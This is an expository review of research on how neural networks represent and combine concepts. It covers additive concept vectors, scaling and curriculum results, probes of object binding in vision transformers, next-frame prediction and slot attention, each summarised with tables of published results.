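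In the first group, the networks relied on spurious features, such as a colour that happened to predict the shape, and lost some of the information about the concepts. In the second, the networks kept all of this information and a probe could find it, but their own classifiers still got 20–40% of the new combinations wrong. The probe did better because its training included those combinations. The position of a new combination could be predicted from the familiar ones only in the third group. The concept vectors in that group were also close to perpendicular, with an average similarity below 0.1 according to one of the paper's summaries and below 0.2 according to the other.

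The 75% boundary is unlikely to hold generally. Some of Sethi and colleagues' models handled every new combination after training on half the grid. Two combinations per value could in principle be enough to recover the additive structure, though training apparently needs many more examples to build it.

The researchers chose the training data, so the experiment is good evidence that more varied data produces both additivity and better performance. It is weaker evidence that either one causes the other, because both improved as the data became more varied, and the researchers did not change a network's additivity while holding its data fixed.

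### A result in favour of scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They report that more data and larger networks are enough for compositional generalization, with no special design.

The researchers build each task from a library of $M$ weight matrices, which they call modules. They make a small network by adding together at most $K$ modules, each with its own strength, and the task is to reproduce that network's outputs. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, even before varying their strengths. An ordinary multilayer network receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce the small network's output. The researchers test it on combinations of modules that they left out of training.

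As the number of training tasks grew, the networks became accurate on tasks they had not been trained on. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, although they have more capacity to memorise.

Redhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that an ordinary network can approximate all the tasks to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of units of order

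$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

This general solution grows in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every task separately requires exponentially more capacity as tasks combine more modules. As the library of modules grows, the general solution therefore needs far less capacity than memorisation. The proof shows that the general solution exists, and experiments show that training finds it. The researchers interpret the experimental result as a bias of deep networks towards simple solutions.

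Redhardt and colleagues also found that, on new tasks, a linear decoder could recover the modules from the activity of a hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.99. This held even when the task description consisted only of example inputs and outputs, from which the same kind of decoder could recover nothing useful directly. The network had therefore inferred the modules and encoded them in a form that a linear decoder can read. However, they measured decodability, which is a weaker property than additivity.

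Much of the apparent disagreement with Uselis and colleagues comes from different uses of the word "scale". More data means more combinations of modules in this experiment, but it meant more pictures of the same combinations in the fourfold test with $k=1$. Redhardt and colleagues also find that scale works only if training covers the tasks well enough. Every module has to appear, and no group of modules may always appear separately from the rest. A grid with $k=1$ breaks the second condition because red and square occur only with each other.

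If a network needs only enough combinations to connect the parts, rather than most of the grid of possible combinations, the number it must be trained on could be large but manageable. A big enough data set might include them without anyone planning it.

### What web-scale data provides

Whether web data makes a network separate its concepts depends on how the combinations are distributed. LAION-400M contains plenty of seats and apples but few or no tiny seats or melted apples. Collecting more pictures from the same sources will mostly add familiar pairings and few new ones. But a common noun still appears with many adjectives, so web data may satisfy the connection requirement for common concepts long before it covers every combination of adjective and noun. Rare concepts are more likely to stay tied to the few contexts where they occur.

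Models trained on such data show a mixed result. Uselis and colleagues took CLIP and a large DINO model, kept their weights fixed, and trained classifiers on part of the FSprites grid. The figures below are for classifiers with hidden layers of their own, tested on the remaining combinations:

| Share of combinations used to train the classifier | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 83% | 74% |
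| 75% | 91% | 79% |
| 93% | 95% | 84% |

All the pretrained models in the study did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so some of what they learned in pretraining carried over. But if they had already separated shape from colour completely, a quarter of the grid should have been enough. Linear classifiers did worse, reaching 86% for DINO and 76% for CLIP at the highest coverage, which suggests that some of the information was not encoded in a simple way. This fits the partial additivity that Uselis and colleagues (2026) found in pretrained models. The test is demanding for these models because the FSprites shapes resemble little on the web.

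In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), less varied training data made models more accurate on familiar combinations and less accurate on new ones. A developer who ran only the usual test, on familiar combinations, would therefore choose the data set that generalizes worse.

Sethi and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately collect the combinations that users are likely to ask for. The controlled experiments support this, but they use simple pictures, usually of one object with two labelled properties. None of these experiments tests the suggestion directly by training large models on two web-scale collections of the same size, one with many more combinations than the other.

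### Teaching the parts first

If most combinations will always be missing from the training data, a developer can instead teach the network the parts separately before testing whether it can combine them.

Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, tried this with a task that combines three rules. One rule picks a property, such as red. Another is a logical condition, such as "both", and the last says which finger to use. Together they could mean "if both stimuli are red, press with the left index finger". Four rules of each type give 64 combinations. The researchers gave a small network with two hidden layers different kinds of preparation, then tested it on all 64 without any training on the full task:

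| Preparation | Accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Single rules | 32% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% |
| Single rules and pairs | 92% |

Training on single rules alone hardly helped. The network also had to be trained to use two rules together, after which it could mostly apply three together. A network without this preparation reached 96% accuracy on four combinations after training on the other 60, but it needed up to 4.23 times as many examples in total.

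Ito and colleagues also computed a parallelism score, which measures whether changing one rule shifts the network's activity in the same direction regardless of the other rules. An additive representation would get a perfect score. The score rose with preparation, and during training it correlated closely with accuracy on the full task ($r=0.88$). Yet adding single rules to the pairs raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without a significant increase in the score, so something other than parallel structure must explain that improvement. The network's task was also easier than a vision model's, because each rule had its own input unit and the parts were therefore separate from the start.

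In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) used a task in which networks had to find the parts themselves. The task is a communication game between two networks. The sender looks at a set of target images and sends a message, which the receiver uses to pick out a matching image from among 20 others. The message consists of vectors from a codebook, a fixed-size list that the networks learn and use like a vocabulary.

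In the first stage, "decompose", the target images share exactly one concept. If the targets are a blue circle and a blue square, the only useful thing to send is a vector for blue. In the second stage, "compose", the targets share several concepts and the sender combines their vectors. The test uses combinations that did not appear in training, and guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

| Data | Compose only | Both stages | Decompose only |
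|---|---|---|---|
| Objects given as lists of five attributes | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 26% | 99% | 81% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| QR codes for the five-attribute objects | 98% | 95% | 48% |

On the first three data sets, the networks could describe new combinations after learning only single concepts. Further training on combinations helped with the coloured shapes but made the digit results slightly worse. The messages also became easier to read. For the coloured shapes, each of the 17 concepts ended up with exactly one vector in the codebook, while networks that skipped the single-concept stage matched concepts to vectors less than half as well.

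The match between vectors and concepts depended on the variety of targets. When Carmeli and colleagues showed the sender one target at a time in the first stage, that match dropped almost to chance, though accuracy on the attribute lists fell only slightly. A sender shown a single blue circle can describe any detail that identifies it and has no reason to isolate blue. As with the red squares, the solution is to use examples that share one property and differ in the rest.

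However, networks could perform well on new combinations without this structure. With another discrete messaging method, networks trained directly on combinations reached 99% accuracy on the attribute lists, although their words matched the concepts only 23% of the time. Learning single concepts first reduced their accuracy to 74%. The benefit of learning single concepts first therefore depended on having a codebook.

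The QR codes encode the same five attributes as the lists, but changing one attribute changes the pattern throughout the image. Networks reached high accuracy on the QR codes with messages that had almost no relation to the attributes. In one case, replacing "ceramic" with "leather" changed all five vectors in the message. On photographs of everyday scenes, the first stage raised accuracy only from 63% to 65%, partly because photographs with one object look very different from those with several.

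Both methods also require someone to know the parts in advance. Ito and colleagues designed a practice task for each rule. Carmeli and colleagues used labels to choose images that share a concept. They also gave the codebook as many vectors as there were concepts and fixed the number of vectors in each message.

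## Which objectives make vision models group the parts of an object?

Most large vision models learn without anyone specifying the parts of objects for them. Their objective may be as simple as filling in hidden areas of a photograph. Some of these models still learn to encode which parts of a picture belong to the same object. How well they do this seems to depend on the objective, but the ranking of objectives also changes with the test researchers use.

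### A probe for pairs of patches

A mug may cover thirty of a vision transformer's patches, and none of their vectors has to represent the whole mug. If the network groups the mug's parts, this should show in how those thirty vectors relate to one another.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this evidence in photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. They divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. Their probe received the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches from the same layer and had to predict whether both patches belonged to one object:

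$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ each map one patch's vector to a shorter vector. The probe takes the dot product of the two shorter vectors, adds a constant $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies one patch's numbers by the other's.

Suppose the shorter list is (1,0) for every patch of a mug and (0,1) for every patch of a plate. The dot product of two patches' lists is then 1 if both patches come from the same object and 0 if they don't, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates same-object pairs from different-object pairs.

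A linear probe scores each of the two patches and adds the scores. This can't work, for the same reason that Lippl and Stachenfeld's models fail on equivalence.

The quadratic probe did beat the linear one, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the relation in quadratic form, which would suit its attention mechanism. But a linear probe of this kind would fail on any representation, so the gap reveals little about the network. Their comparisons with three other probes are more informative:

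- One probe assigned each patch to a class, such as car, and checked whether the classes matched. This treats two parked cars as one object. It did worse than the quadratic probe, so the vectors contain more than the category.
- Another first assigned each patch to a particular object and then compared the assignments. It also did worse, apparently because forcing each patch into one object discards information that a direct comparison can use.
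- A restricted quadratic probe could multiply only matching entries of the original vectors. It did worse than the full version, so the information is spread across many units.

### Four objectives, one ranking

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table shows how much better the quadratic probe did on the best layer of four large models:

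| Model | What training rewards | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching outputs for different views of a picture | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | Naming the main object | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

The masked autoencoder (MAE) result is even weaker than it looks, because simply applying a single cut-off to the distance between two patches' vectors reached 77.16%. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since the smallest DINOv2 model reached 86.7%, more than any large model trained with another objective, and the giant DINOv2 model did slightly worse than the large one.

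Li and colleagues suggest why three of the objectives might reward grouping, though they did not test these explanations. DINOv2 trains one copy of the network to match another copy's output for a different view of the same picture. If one view shows a dog's head and the other its back legs, both copies can produce similar outputs by encoding the dog. A supervised network is trained to name the main object, so combining the evidence from ears, fur and tail helps. CLIP's captions contain phrases such as "the red car", which apply to all the patches of the car.

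They offer no explanation for MAE, but *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) suggests one. In a simplified masked autoencoder, training favoured pixels at the borders of patches, because these are the most useful for reconstructing neighbouring patches. A network can often continue a brick texture or a straight edge into a hidden patch without encoding which object the patch belongs to.

This explanation is incomplete, because nearby pixels help less when most of the picture is missing. In the same work, hiding more of the picture made the model draw on more distant regions. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that a masked autoencoder's patches already fall into two useful clusters early in training. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026), even individual patches carried information about the pictured object's class. Reconstruction therefore seems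 to encourage some grouping, which the probe may have missed.

The four models differ in their training images as well as their objectives, and the test gave DINOv2 an advantage. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole, but CLIP takes smaller inputs, so the researchers cut each photograph into several crops for it. Two patches of the same car could fall in different crops, and CLIP would then encode each patch without access to the other.

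### Two zebras at the same distance

A probe can score well on random pairs of patches without distinguishing individual objects, because neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object and a patch of dog and a patch of sofa never do. Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) removed both shortcuts in *Objects as Addresses* by comparing pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two different zebras in the same photograph. They matched the distance and direction between the patches.

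The measure of success was the chance that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair, where 0.5 is guessing. On photographs from COCO, another collection with outlined objects, ranking pairs by distance alone gave 0.79 before the matching and no better than guessing afterwards.

The researchers trained no probe. They used quantities that the network already computes for attention, the step that passes information between patches. Each patch has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its vector. The network compares a patch's query with every patch's key to get a set of weights, and then passes the patch a weighted average of the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in components called heads. For each model, the researchers chose the head that best separated individuals on 102 photographs and then tested it on 1,414 others:

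| Model | Similarity of patch vectors | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.765 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.746 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.738 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.625 |

MAE, the weakest model in the earlier test, shares first place here, and the supervised model drops from second place to last. Part of the reason may be that telling a dog from a sofa raised a model's score on the earlier probe but doesn't on this test. Scores also depend on which of a model's internal vectors are tested. Sabri and colleagues also clustered patches by the part of the query that directs attention to a region of the picture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the true objects, these clusters scored 0.617 for MAE and 0.615 for DINOv2, compared with 0.177 and 0.289 for clusters based on the models' final patch vectors. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric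 Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) likewise found object information in DINO's queries, keys and values across many layers, so a test of one layer's output can underestimate a model.

To see how attention separates individuals, Sabri and colleagues calculated the average position each patch attends to, which they call its address. In DINOv2, a person's head and torso look different but have similar addresses. Addresses distinguished parts of the same person from parts of different people with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the patch vectors. They also pasted two identical zebras into a scene. Each zebra had its own address, and moving one shifted its address by 4.68 patches on average and the other's by 0.98.

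In a test picture with several red cars, Li and colleagues' probe could tell two identical cars apart in DINOv2's middle layers, but near the top it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. In the other study, the pasted zebras remained distinct in an attention head in layer 10 of 12. The patch vectors may lose the distinction between identical objects while some attention heads keep it, although the two studies used different sizes of DINOv2.

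The ranking changes again when models are tested on which colour goes with which shape. Huang and colleagues compared DINOv2-Large with a CLIP model of similar size, using a measure of binding information that excludes what the features alone reveal. CLIP captured 47.7% of this information in scenes of coloured shapes, and DINOv2 captured 41.8%. CLIP also led on computer-generated 3D scenes, by 68.1% to 61.0%, and on the colours of objects in photographs, but DINOv2 led on a broader set of attributes. Captions often name an object together with its colour, which may be why CLIP does well at matching colours to objects.

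### Object or neighbourhood?

A high average accuracy can also hide differences within an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained the same kind of probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then examined only the same-object pairs. The farther apart the two patches were, the less likely the probe was to link them. A simple curve fitted the decline:

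$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Here $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and $c$ is the level where it settles. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 and $c$ at about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline. In MAE, the probe was close to chance even for nearby patches, as in Li and colleagues' results.

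On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of patch pairs from objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% from objects that covered 64 or more. When accuracy was plotted against the distance between patches, objects of different sizes gave almost the same curve. This suggests that large objects are harder mainly because their patches can be farther apart.

The signal looks more like local coherence, meaning that adjacent patches seem to continue one another, than a label for each particular object. If every patch of a bus carried the same label for that bus, the distance between patches wouldn't matter. Singal notes that some decline with distance is expected because nearby patches tend to look alike. What remains at long range seems to follow category. Even after Singal matched the pairs for distance, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects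 of the same class than two objects of different classes. A simple threshold on the similarity of the vectors showed a gap of only about 5 or 6 points.

Local coherence could still help find objects. If the front of a bus links to its middle and the middle links to its back, a later step could join the whole bus by following the chain. The chain would break where something hides part of the bus, and it could wrongly continue into a second bus parked against the first. Some examples from Li and colleagues go beyond local coherence. In a picture of overlapping deer, their probe connected separate visible regions of the same animal. The shared addresses of heads and torsos also suggest more than local coherence, because Sabri and colleagues had matched the distances.

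In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether networks use continuous outlines as a local cue. They trained the same kind of probe on pictures of two identical blobs, so colour and shape couldn't distinguish them. They then broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling them within each blob. The probe became less accurate but stayed well above chance, so continuous outlines help but are not the only cue. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe wasn't trained on such pictures.

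They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that connect neighbouring patches when an outline runs smoothly from one to the next. These heads appeared in models trained with each of the four kinds of objective. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages, the probe often lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Following an outline is useful for many objectives, which may be why so many models develop this kind of grouping.

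### Does the network use the grouping?

In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues also took the part of each patch's vector that the same-object probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of a picture. They then retrained one simple readout to mark the regions that belong to each class and another to mark each individual object. The scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, so higher is better. The last column gives DINOv2's own training loss, where lower is better.

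| Share of patches shuffled | Classes | Individual objects | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Another experiment used the human outlines to try to improve the signal, replacing this part of each patch's vector with the average over its object. The score for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%. The score for classes rose to 44.9% when the vectors were moved halfway to the average, but fell to 43.6% when they were replaced completely. The gain was surprisingly small, given that the outlines contain much of the answer.

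The rise in training loss suggests that grouping helps DINOv2 meet its objective. But shuffling almost any informative part of the vectors might do similar damage, and the paper doesn't report the effect of shuffling an equally large part unrelated to objects. The part that the probe uses may also contain information about colour, texture or category. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a clean split between features and grouping, and did not establish a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks. Their abstract is less cautious and presents the damage as a sign that grouping serves the training objective.

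Sabri and colleagues did include a control of this kind. In 215 photographs, they took a patch on one person and edited its query in a single DINOv2 head so that it specified the same region as the query of a patch on another person. They scored attention from −1, all on the first person, to +1, all on the second. The edit moved the average from −0.50 to +0.22, while random changes of the same size that did not alter the specified region left it at −0.49. The edited part of the query therefore controls where the head's attention goes. But two later heads still attended more to the first person, so the edit did not change which person the patch belonged to throughout the network. The experiment measured attention, not success on a task.

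### Predicting the next frame

To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers need to train the same network on the same data and change only what training rewards. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, did this with small image networks and five video datasets:

- coloured cubes that move on a grid
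- three bodies that interact physically
- four dSprites shapes that move, turn and change size
- simulated 3D scenes with the same five cubes each time
- simulated 3D scenes in which the number and kind of objects vary

One version of the network learned by next-state prediction. It turned the current frame into a vector $z_t$ and had to predict the vector of the next frame, $z_{t+1}$. For the cubes and the dSprites shapes, it also received the action $a_t$ applied to the objects. With $d$ as the part of the network that makes the prediction, the loss was

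$$\lVert z_{t+1} - d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2 + \max\left(0,\; m - \lVert z^{-} - d(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is small when the prediction is close to the next frame's vector. The second penalises predictions that are too close to $z^{-}$, the vector of some other frame, with $m$ setting the threshold. Without the second term, the network could give every frame the same vector and predict perfectly.

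The other version learned from single frames. It was trained to give a frame and a distorted copy of it similar vectors, far from the vectors of other frames. This objective is also contrastive, but it is static because it does not use the order of the frames.

To test whether the networks separated objects, Saanum and colleagues used pairs of frames in which only one object had changed. They trained a linear classifier to identify that object from the absolute difference in each unit's activity between the two frames. With the most training data, next-state prediction gave close to 100% accuracy on the cubes and the three bodies and around 70% on the harder datasets, while the static version stayed near chance.

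The counting argument for additive representations may explain why. Five cubes that can each be in 25 places have almost ten million arrangements, but only 125 combinations of a cube and a place. A static network can tell frames apart with any code that differs between arrangements. A network that must predict what happens when the red cube moves benefits from encoding that cube's position the same way wherever the other four are. Otherwise, it would have to relearn the effect of the same push for each arrangement of the other cubes.

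But DINOv2 also learns by matching views of still pictures, and it groups the parts of objects fairly well. The data may explain the difference. In most of Saanum and colleagues' datasets, the same few objects appear in every video, so recognising them doesn't help to tell frames apart. The photographs DINOv2 trains on show different things, so recognising a dog in two views helps to match them. The experiments also used different kinds of networks and different tests, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the data.

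Saanum and colleagues found a similar benefit from prediction in autoencoders, which redraw a frame from its vector. Autoencoders that drew the next frame generally separated objects better than those that redrew the current one. On the 3D scenes, however, those that redrew the current frame produced better pictures of new arrangements even though they separated the objects less well, so a network can apparently redraw a scene well without making its objects easy to tell apart.

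*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) uses prediction to define objects directly. Its model generates several possible futures for a scene after a virtual poke, and pixels that consistently move together count as one object. This lets a computer carry out Peters and Kriegeskorte's test of pulling on part of a scene.

### Separate objects, shared units

Even when the classifier could almost always identify which object had changed, the networks did not represent each object with separate units. Suppose that moving the red cube changes two units by (0.1, 0.9), and moving the blue cube changes them by (0.9, 0.1). A linear classifier can tell the cubes apart by checking which unit changed more, even though both units respond to both cubes.

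Saanum and colleagues think that this overlap may help prediction. In their next-state networks, pushing the red cube in one direction changed the activity in much the same way as pushing the blue cube in that direction. If a network represents the movement of both cubes in the same way, what it learns about pushing one can carry over to the other. In a comparison model with slots, which reserve a separate vector for each object, the same action on different objects produced less similar changes. The networks without slots predicted the videos at least as well as the slot model. But the benefit of the overlap is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not vary it while keeping everything else the same.

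Overlap makes the network harder for a person to understand. If the first unit changes by 0.1, the red cube may have moved normally or the blue cube may have moved slightly, and the only way to tell is to check the second unit. Switching off the first unit to remove the blue cube would also disturb the red one. With hundreds of units and several objects, a person needs a trained classifier to identify which object changed.

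Some of the measured overlap may come from the choice of coordinates. Suppose moving one object changes a pair of units by (0.7, 0.7) and moving another changes them by (−0.7, 0.7). These changes are perpendicular, like the steps for blue and circle, but the test ignores signs, so both become (0.7, 0.7) and the objects look completely entangled. Rotating the coordinates would remove this kind of overlap, but it can't give two objects separate axes if their movements change the activity in nearly the same direction, as they would if the objects shared a code for movement.

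## Do networks with built-in object slots generalise better?

A network that learns about objects on its own can store several of them in the same units. To prevent this, designers can give the network slots, one vector per object, and make it divide every picture among them. If a cup always has its own vector, later layers can reuse what they have learned about cups whatever else is in the picture.

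In theory and in small experiments, slots can handle new arrangements of familiar objects, though they need extra training to do it well. When an object's own properties form a new combination, slots help in some tests and hurt in others. In large models that answer questions about photographs, slots usually do worse than ordinary patch vectors.

### How slot attention works

Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced the most widely used method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). An image network first turns the picture into patch vectors. Slot attention then sorts their contents into a small number of slots, often seven:

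1. Each slot starts as a random vector, drawn from a distribution that the network learned in training.
2. The network compares every patch with every slot and divides the patch's weight among the slots, giving more to those it matches better.
3. Each slot takes a weighted average of the patches.
4. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous vector.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times, for example three.

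In symbols, the weight of patch $i$ for slot $j$ and the slot's new average are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(k_i\cdot q_l/\sqrt d)}, \qquad \tilde s_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_i A_{ij}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors computed from the patch, $q_j$ is a vector computed from the slot, and $d$ is the number of entries in $k_i$ and $q_j$. The weights of each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a slot can get more of a patch only if other slots get less. In ordinary attention, the weights of each slot would instead add up to 1 across the patches, and two slots could both put most of their weight on the same cup.

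*When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to soft k-means, a method that sorts points into clusters by repeatedly moving each cluster's centre to the average of its points. Suppose four patches have the one-number features 1, 2, 8 and 9, and two slots start at 4 and 6. If each patch gives 90% of its weight to the nearer slot, the slots move to averages of 2.2 and 7.8. The slots are now farther apart, so the next round divides the patches more sharply. If 99% of the weight now goes to the nearer slot, the averages are about 1.6 and 8.4. In slot attention, the recurrent network controls how far each slot moves. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) credits this control with preventing sudden changes from noisy updates.

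None of these steps is defined in terms of objects. Training pushes the network to find them because a decoder has to reconstruct the scene from the slots alone. A common decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask marking the region the slot accounts for, then uses the masks to combine the pictures. A slot can hold only limited information, so using one for a whole cup, whose patches share a colour and a position, is more efficient than using it for half a cup and half a plate.

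Reconstructing pixels works well for simple computer-generated scenes but less well for photographs. A method called DINOSAUR instead reconstructs the patch vectors of a pretrained DINO model. It therefore starts with whatever grouping DINO has already learned.

### When slots are guaranteed to match objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out conditions under which a network must give each object its own slot. They assume that a fixed number of objects generate each picture, and that a short list of numbers describes each object. Two conditions concern the pictures:

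- Each pixel depends on at most one object.
- The parts of an object share information. However someone divides its pixels into two groups, describing the groups separately takes more numbers than describing them together.

The network must also be able to reconstruct every picture perfectly, and each pixel it draws must depend on at most one slot. Each slot must have exactly as many numbers as are used to describe each object.

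A small example shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose a picture has two objects, each described by three numbers: a colour, the shape of its left half and the shape of its right half. The network has two slots with three numbers each. If one slot drew the left halves of both objects, it would need four numbers, two for colour and two for shape, but it only has room for three. Drawing one whole object takes exactly three, so the only arrangement that fits is one object per slot.

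The theorem allows objects to be correlated, as cups and tables are. But it doesn't cover glass, reflections or the edges where one object hides another, because a pixel there can depend on two objects. It also assumes that every combination of objects can occur in training.

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) removed that last assumption. In this setting, training has to include every possible version of each object, but not every pairing. If two scenes are permitted in training, any scene between them must be permitted too. The network needs two further properties to handle the missing pairings.

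The decoder has to be additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures:

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{k} \varphi_k(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is a slot and $\varphi_k$ is the function that draws it. If the decoder can draw a red square and a blue triangle in separate training pictures, it can draw them together, because it draws each shape using only that shape's slot.

The encoder, which turns pictures into slots, has no such guarantee, because it may never have processed a picture with both shapes. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a training step in which the network swaps some slots between two training pictures, draws the resulting scene and encodes the drawing. The loss penalises differences between the recovered slots and the ones used to draw the scene.

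The test used pictures of two shapes that never overlap, on a black background. The table gives $R^2$ scores, where 1 is perfect, for how well each object's properties could be predicted from its slot and how well the network redrew new pictures.

| Version of slot attention | Slots, familiar pairings | Slots, new pairings | Redrawing, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
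| With additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With practice on swapped slots too | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots too | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Slots alone left a clear gap between familiar and new pairings, even in very simple pictures. Training on swapped slots closed most of the gap for the slots, and removing the random start greatly improved the drawings. Switching to an additive decoder changed the results by less than they varied between training runs.

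These remedies would be harder to apply to photographs. The standard decoder isn't additive because its masks compete for each pixel, and this competition is useful when one object hides another. Swapping slots at random could also produce impossible scenes, such as ones with two backgrounds.

The theorem covers new combinations of objects, provided every version of each object appears in training. It doesn't apply to a blue square if all the squares in training were red. Handling that case would require each slot's contents to be organised by colour and shape, and dividing a picture into slots doesn't ensure this.

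### A benchmark of unfamiliar objects

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues tested combinations of properties within objects. They generated pictures in three artificial worlds: CLEVRTex, with textured geometric shapes and a few other items; Super-CLEVR, with vehicles; and MOVi-C, with household items. Each combination of properties is one object type, so CLEVRTex's eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials make 192 types.

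In each world, the researchers held back 20% of the types for testing. Training on CLEVRTex and MOVi-C used 80% of all types in the easy version, 40% in the medium and 20% in the hard. Every version had 40,000 training pictures with three to six objects each, so only the variety of objects changed. Each picture came with an average of 42 questions, on topics such as the number, shape or material of objects.

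The researchers compared DINOv2's patch vectors with slots from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR that reconstructs DINOv2's vectors. They trained a separate transformer to answer the questions from either the patch vectors or the slots. The small version of this transformer had two layers and the large version had five.

DINOv2 supplies 256 patch vectors per picture and the slot model supplies only seven, so the answering model needs much less compute with slots. To separate the effect of having fewer vectors from the effect of slots, the researchers also trained a layer that compresses the 256 patch vectors to seven. The table shows accuracy on the held-back object types in CLEVRTex. The third and fourth columns show changes from the patch result, in percentage points.

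| Answering model and training set | Patches | Slots | Compressed patches | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | −1.2 | 94.6% |
| Small, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | −4.8 | 89.0% |
| Small, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | −2.3 | 70.2% |
| Large, easy | 85.4% | −2.9 | −6.5 | 99.2% |
| Large, medium | 70.3% | +3.0 | −2.4 | 97.5% |
| Large, hard | 55.4% | +0.1 | −1.7 | 76.2% |

Slots helped the small answering model most. A model with only two layers probably has trouble working out which of 256 patches belong together, and slots group them in advance. With more layers and more varied training data, the model can apparently learn to group the patches itself, and then their extra detail becomes an advantage.

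The 2.9-point loss may come from having too few slots. With eleven slots instead of seven, the large answering model reached 85.7% on the easy version, slightly above the result for patches.

Using a small number of vectors isn't enough to match slots. Compressed patches did worse than slots in every row, and seven vectors made by k-means clustering did much worse still. But having few vectors does seem to help. When the researchers expanded the seven slots to 256 vectors, most of the gain disappeared, except for the small model trained on the medium version.

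CLEVRTex was also the world most favourable to slots of the three. In the other two, slots changed the small answering model's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points and the large one's by between −3.5 and +0.4. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalization. With the large answering model, though, the results on the hard versions were practically tied, with slots gaining at most 0.4 points.

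The case for slots is stronger when data or computation is limited. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the best result for slots, and three times as much to finish 3.5 points ahead. Slots also tended to do better than patches with fewer training pictures. However, these comparisons include only the answering model's computation. Kapl and colleagues had already trained a slot model for 300,000 steps on pictures from each training set, but left DINOv2's weights unchanged. Some of the advantage of slots could therefore come from earlier training on the textures in those pictures.

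### Why perfect descriptions still fail

The last column of the table shows results for what Kapl and colleagues call an oracle, whose answering model receives a list of every object's true properties. It therefore doesn't have to perceive the objects or work out which colour belongs to which shape. In CLEVRTex, the large version answered at least 99.6% of questions correctly on familiar object types. On new types, its accuracy was 99.2% after easy training but 76.2% after hard training.

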